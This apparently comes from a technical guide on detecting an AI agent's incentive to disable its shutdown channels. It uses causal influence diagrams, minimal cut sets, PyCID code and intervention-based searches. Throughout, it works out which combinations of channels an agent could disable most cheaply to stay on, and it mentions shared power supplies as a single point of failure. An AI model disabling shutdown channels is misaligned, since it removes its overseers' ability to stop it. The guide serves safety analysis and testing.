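In the two-channel example, the agent can disable C1 but not the backup, C2, and staying on is worth 1. Step 1 flags C1, S and U for an instrumental control incentive (ICI) and rules out C2. Because the rule at S is "or", the total effect of disabling C1 is 0 if C2 always works, but joint control of C1 and C2 is worth 1. Lowering the backup's reliability to 0.95 raises the total effect to 0.05, which the analyst can compare with what the agent loses by disabling C1. In step 6, the analyst would look for a single way to turn off both channels, such as a shared power supply or an administrator command.

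Only step 1 can rule out an ICI for every possible set of numbers. A zero in step 3 applies to one set of numbers and one action. Farquhar and colleagues used only step 1 in their theorem about MONA, so they could rule out incentives but not confirm them.

### Minimal cut sets

Reliability engineers have a standard way to find the sets for step 4, which they call minimal cut sets. A cut set is a set of components whose joint failure makes the system fail, and it is minimal if no smaller set inside it would do the same. A shutdown system fails when the agent stays on, so its minimal cut sets are the minimal combinations of channels that an agent could disable to avoid shutdown.

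An analyst who knows the stop rule can derive the minimal cut sets by writing down when the stop does not occur. Suppose the stop occurs if C3 works, or if C1 and C2 both work. The agent then stays on if C3 is off and at least one of C1 and C2 is off, so the minimal cut sets are {C1, C3} and {C2, C3}.

| Stop occurs if | Minimal cut sets |
|---|---|
| Any one of three channels works | {C1, C2, C3} |
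| At least two of three work | {C1, C2}, {C1, C3}, {C2, C3} |
| All three work | {C1}, {C2}, {C3} |
| C3 works, or C1 and C2 both work | {C1, C3}, {C2, C3} |

If channels never fail on their own, the agent's best plan is either to do nothing or to disable the minimal cut set with the lowest total penalty among those it can reach. For the last rule in the table, suppose that staying on is worth 10 to the agent and that disabling C1, C2 and C3 carries penalties of 2, 5 and 6. Disabling {C1, C3} has a total penalty of 8 and leaves a net gain of 2, while disabling {C2, C3} has a total penalty of 11 and is not worthwhile. Raising the penalty for disabling C1 from 2 to 5 would be enough to deter the agent.

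An analyst who does not know the rule may have to test every combination of working and disabled channels. There are 2ⁿ combinations for n channels, or 1,048,576 for twenty. Without further assumptions, the analyst can't skip any of them, because the stop might fail in only one combination, and testing the others would not reveal it.

An analyst who knows the rule can skip the testing, but the list of sets may still be long. If a stop needs eleven of twenty channels, disabling any ten prevents it, and there are 184,756 ways to choose ten. The analyst can then start with the channels the agent can disable most easily.

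Minimal cut sets also leave out the partial gains that are possible when channels sometimes fail without the agent disabling them. In the two-channel example, the only minimal cut set is {C1, C2}, but if the backup fails 5% of the time, disabling C1 alone still gains the agent 0.05. Step 5 covers these gains.

### Calculating with PyCID

PyCID, the Python library by Fox and colleagues, automates much of this work for models with known probabilities. For a graph with one decision, it runs the path tests for value of control and an ICI, and tests for a response incentive and the value of observing a variable. Given the probabilities, it can find the best policy and compute total effects. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pycid* also lists a function that computes value of control as a number.

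The following code sets up the two-channel model with a backup that works 95% of the time.

```python
import pycid

cid = pycid.CID(
    [("D", "C1"), ("C1", "S"), ("C2", "S"), ("S", "U")],
    decisions=["D"], utilities=["U"])

print(pycid.admits_ici_list(cid, "D"))    # D, C1, S, U
print(pycid.admits_voc_list(cid))         # C1, C2, S, U

cid.add_cpds(
    D=[0, 1],                             # 0 = leave, 1 = disable
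    C1=lambda D: 1 - D,
    C2=pycid.bernoulli(0.95),
    S=lambda C1, C2: max(C1, C2),
    U=lambda S: 1 - S)

print(cid.expected_utility(context={"D": 0}))    # 0
print(cid.expected_utility(context={"D": 1}))    # 0.05
print(cid.expected_utility(context={"D": 1},
                           intervention={"C2": 0}))    # 1
```

The comments give the expected results. The first two depend only on the graph, so they would be the same for any backup. PyCID includes D in its list of ICIs because the decision lies on its own path to utility. The next two results differ by 0.05, the total effect of disabling C1. In the last line, someone switches C2 off. This raises the agent's best result from 0.05 to 1, so the value of control of C2 is 0.95.

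An analyst carries out step 5 by changing 0.95 to other values. Fox and colleagues recommend the library for exploring how a quantity varies with a model's parameters in this way. The code in their 2021 paper needs a small change to run today, because the library now requires function argument names to match the capitalization of the variables.

PyCID's developers planned a numerical ICI test in 2021, but the package apparently still lacks one. Its release notes mention neither the test nor support for structural causal models. The newest version as of December 2026 is 0.8.2.

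In the two-channel model, an analyst can also get the answer by keeping D at "disable" and intervening to set C1 to 1. Expected utility falls from 0.05 to 0, so C1 has an ICI. This shortcut works because D alone determines C1. It may fail if the action also has a random effect on another variable that influences both C1 and utility, because conditional probabilities do not determine the counterfactual in the definition.

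### Changing one component at a time

If nobody knows the functions, an analyst has to intervene on the system and observe the result. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks do this routinely. In activation patching, they run a network on two slightly different inputs, copy one component's activity from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains why testing causes one at a time can miss redundant ones. Suppose that either of two artificial neurons is enough to raise a third close to its maximum. When both are active, switching off one barely changes the third, so a researcher who tests them separately might conclude that neither matters. Mueller supports this argument with earlier findings of redundancy in neural networks, not with an experiment on overdetermined outcomes.

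Preemption is easier to detect than two sufficient causes acting together. Researchers have found "backup heads" in language models, components that take over when another component stops working. To find more of them, researchers can switch off the components they already know about and search again. When two sufficient causes are active together, neither shows up in the initial search, so researchers have no obvious place to look next.

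One objection is that neural networks are continuous, so even a partly redundant component should have some measurable effect. Mueller replies that researchers often keep only components whose effect exceeds a threshold, which discards small effects. Mueller also argues that missing even a few components can matter, because a network may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would make the omissions systematic. But Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of several components usually add up.

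Mueller recommends activating inactive components as well as switching off active ones. Two related methods compare two inputs. "Noising" starts from a normal run and disrupts components, while "denoising" starts from a disrupted run and restores them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports that most work on finding circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a task, uses only noising.

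The same two designs apply to shutdown channels. The next table gives the directly calculated change in the agent's utility for ten channels that always work unless disabled. It assumes that staying on adds 10 to the agent's utility and that disabling a channel carries no penalty.

| Stop rule | Disable one, others working | Restore one, others disabled | Disable all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one channel is enough | 0 | −10 | 10 |
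| The stop needs five channels | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| The stop needs all ten | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Each channel cuts a tenth of the power | 1 | −1 | 10 |
| The channels have no effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If any one of the ten channels is enough to cause the stop, restoring them one at a time while the others stay disabled will show this, but disabling them one at a time will not. If the stop needs five channels, both designs give zero for every channel, just as they would if the channels had no effect. Of the three designs, only disabling all ten together distinguishes these two cases. The three designs use 22 of the 1,024 possible settings.

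Mueller considers greedy search a reasonable compromise when there are too many combinations to test. It adds one component at a time, choosing whichever has the largest effect. If all the channels start out working, however, disabling any single one has no effect under either of the first two rules, so the search would have no basis for its first choice.

Searching in the opposite direction works better here. The analyst disables all ten channels, confirms that the agent stays on, and then restores the channels one at a time. The analyst disables a channel again if restoring it brings back the stop, and otherwise leaves it working. The channels still disabled at the end form a minimal cut set. If the stop needs five working channels, the first four stay restored and the other six form the set.

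This takes 11 tests but finds only one set, and which set it finds depends on the order of restoration. It assumes that disabling a channel never causes a stop. Cutting a channel's power to disable it would violate that assumption if the channel stops the agent when it loses power. If results vary by chance, the analyst needs to repeat each test. Because the search begins with every safeguard off, it belongs in a simulation or an isolated test system.

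### Redundant, unique and synergistic effects

The results of single and joint interventions can also show how influence is divided among variables. Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, begins with the largest difference that setting a variable, or a set of variables, can make to the expected outcome. Let M₁ and M₂ be this difference for each of two variables, and M₁₂ the difference for both together. Jansma's definitions then give

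redundant part = min(M₁, M₂);
part unique to variable 1 = M₁ − min(M₁, M₂);
synergistic part = M₁₂ − max(M₁, M₂).

The redundant part is influence that either variable has by itself, and the synergistic part is influence that requires changing both. Jansma tested the method on logic gates whose two inputs are each independently 1 with probability p. The definitions give these results.

| Gate | Redundant | Unique to the first input | Synergistic |
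|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 − p | 0 | p |
| AND | p | 0 | 1 − p |
| XOR (exactly one input is 1) | \|1 − 2p\| | 0 | 1 − \|1 − 2p\| |
| COPY (output equals the first input) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A stop with two channels that each work 95% of the time is an OR gate with p = 0.95. In Jansma's sense, its influence over the outcome is 5% redundant and 95% synergistic. Most of the influence is synergistic because preventing a stop usually requires disabling both channels. Engineers would still call the channels redundant, because either one can stop the agent.

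The split between unique, redundant and synergistic influence depends on the circumstances, including the agent's own policy. In the two-channel example, C1 always works until the agent disables it, and C2 works 95% of the time. While the agent leaves C1 alone, 0.05 of the influence is unique to C1 and 0.95 is synergistic. After the agent disables C1, 0.05 is redundant and 0.95 is unique to C2.

Jansma's measure gives the size of an influence but not its direction, so it can't replace the value of control. An agent that wants to stay on has no use for the power to cause a stop. Yet if both channels worked only 5% of the time, the redundant part would be 0.95, because switching on either channel would almost always cause a stop that would not otherwise have happened.

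Jansma also applied a version that keeps the direction of an effect to a language model that rates how positive a sentence is. The experiment added words to 25 base sentences, such as "this movie is". The negative effect of "horribly bad" was largely redundant, since either word is negative alone, whereas "not bad" had a strong positive synergy. The check is useful because readers can judge whether the results make sense, but it involved only two words at a time.

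The number of parts grows fast, from 4 for two variables to 18 for three and 166 for four, because the method also includes overlaps between sets, such as influence shared by C3 and the pair {C1, C2}. Jansma puts the practical limit at about five variables. Calculating only some of the synergistic parts still gives a lower bound on the total synergy, since none of the parts can be negative. There is no agreed definition of redundancy, and Jansma notes that critics consider the minimum too simple.

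### Sampling combinations

For larger systems, an analyst can test a random sample of combinations. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) uses sampling to estimate how much each variable contributed to an outcome. On each draw, the method picks a random set of possible causes to change and a random set of other variables to hold at their actual values. It then simulates the outcome twice, once with those causes at their actual values and once with them changed. A variable scores higher on necessity if changing it moves the outcome further, and higher on sufficiency if holding it at its actual value keeps the outcome closer to what happened.

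They tested the method on an artificial model with a known structure:

E = 5L₁ + 10L₂ + max(5O₁, 5O₂) + 5P × gate.

The outcome E is overdetermined in the "max" term, because only the larger of O₁ and O₂ counts and the other is a partial backup. L₂ sets the gate to 1 or 0, so P sometimes has no effect. A seventh quantity, D, never affects E and provides a baseline for noise.

With 20,000 draws per intervention, differences above about 0.151 counted as more than noise. When O₁ and O₂ were close, their necessity scores differed by only 0.093, but the larger one scored 0.347 higher on sufficiency. When one was much larger, the sufficiency gap was 0.529. The method could therefore distinguish the main contributor from its backup even when necessity alone could not.

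Urbaniak and colleagues report success on all ten of their listed checks, but they had considered twelve, and the other two, both about P, failed at this sample size. The test also differs from the shutdown example, where two working channels contribute equally, so there is no larger one to identify.

A second test measured how the method scales. It used copies of a problem in which one person's stone breaks a bottle and a second person's stone would have broken it otherwise. With a limit of one hour of computing time, checking every combination became too slow at about 17 variables. Sampling worked up to between 73 and 145 variables, depending on the settings, and identified the correct cause more than 85% of the time up to about 60 variables. Each bottle had two candidate causes, so guessing would have been right half the time.

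Sampling can miss an effect that appears only when a whole set of causes is changed together. In the scaling test, the method first drew the number of possible causes to change, up to a chosen maximum, and then drew a set of that size. Suppose an analyst used this procedure on ten channels that are certain to work, any one of which is enough to stop the agent. With a maximum of ten, one draw in ten would disable every channel and reveal the effect. With a maximum of nine, no draw would disable them all, so every channel would have a necessity score of zero however many draws the analyst took. The maximum must be at least the size of the smallest cut set, and the analyst may not know that size in advance.

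The method also needs a causal model that can simulate what would have happened under other conditions. An analyst without one must first fit one to data. If the backup never failed in those data, they contain no direct evidence of what disabling C1 would do when the backup has failed, and running more simulations from the fitted model can't supply it. The analyst would have to take the backup offline in a test and try both actions.
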